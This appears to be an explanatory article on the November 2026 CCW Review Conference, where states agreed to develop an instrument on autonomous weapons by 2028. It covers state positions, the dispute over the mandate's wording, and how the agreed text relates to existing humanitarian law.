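The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the Group's work. By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were parties to the Convention, a majority of its 128 parties. In October, 163 states voted in a United Nations General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A majority can pass a resolution there, but it can't open negotiations under the CCW.

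Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Türkiye had already insisted in September that the Group's work should neither lead to nor form the basis of a legally binding instrument.

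According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations then objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and the conference settled on "develop". Governments now have until 2028 to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend what its legal status should be, and a binding protocol is one possibility, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

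Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

The conference's Swiss president said that the coming work would clarify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. This is the two-tier approach that Norway and Switzerland defended in September, so it seems likely to carry over into the next round. The United States rejects a binding outcome, but it said that the September draft dealt well with this balance, which is a modest sign of agreement on structure.

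### What the agreed words commit states to

The mandate commits governments to two years of work and a recommendation, but not to any result. The set of elements from September does not by itself create new duties. France reminded delegations that the text was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one.

Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, made the most explicit statement about the text's legal effect. It said that every "must" in the text reflects a state's existing obligations and applies to each state only as far as its own obligations go. It added that accepting the wording did not mean accepting these rules as customary law, which would also bind states outside the Protocol. It also denied that the words on human judgement and control set any standard beyond existing IHL or called for constant direct control of a weapon.

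The text's sentence on legal reviews repeats the duty to review new weapons that parties to Additional Protocol I already have under Article 36. On Türkiye's reading, it adds nothing for states outside the Protocol. Ukraine argued that reviews are an emerging standard that the text could promote, since some states outside the Protocol have developed effective review procedures and some parties have none. Both views can be right, because governments can start to treat a practice as normal long before they accept it as law.

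Many of the provisions are weakly worded, even for guidance. The December text used "should" for its limits on targets, time, area and engagements, and presented them as examples of measures that states could take. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, worried in September that later drafts would let governments treat such measures as a list of options. Sri Lanka objected to the phrase "as feasible" in the paragraph on human judgement, because it could turn a legal duty into a matter of operational preference.

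Governments have therefore left the hardest questions to existing law. These include how confident a user must be about a weapon's effects, whether "any radar in this valley" is a specific military objective, and where one attack ends and the next begins. The clause on effects, if it survived, takes its standard from international humanitarian law. Without the clause, a commander who can't limit a weapon's effects would still break the rule against indiscriminate attacks.

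A binding protocol would change more, because it could turn the limits on targets, time, area and engagements into obligations. But any one of the 128 parties could still block it in 2028, and like Amended Protocol II on mines, it would bind only the governments that joined.
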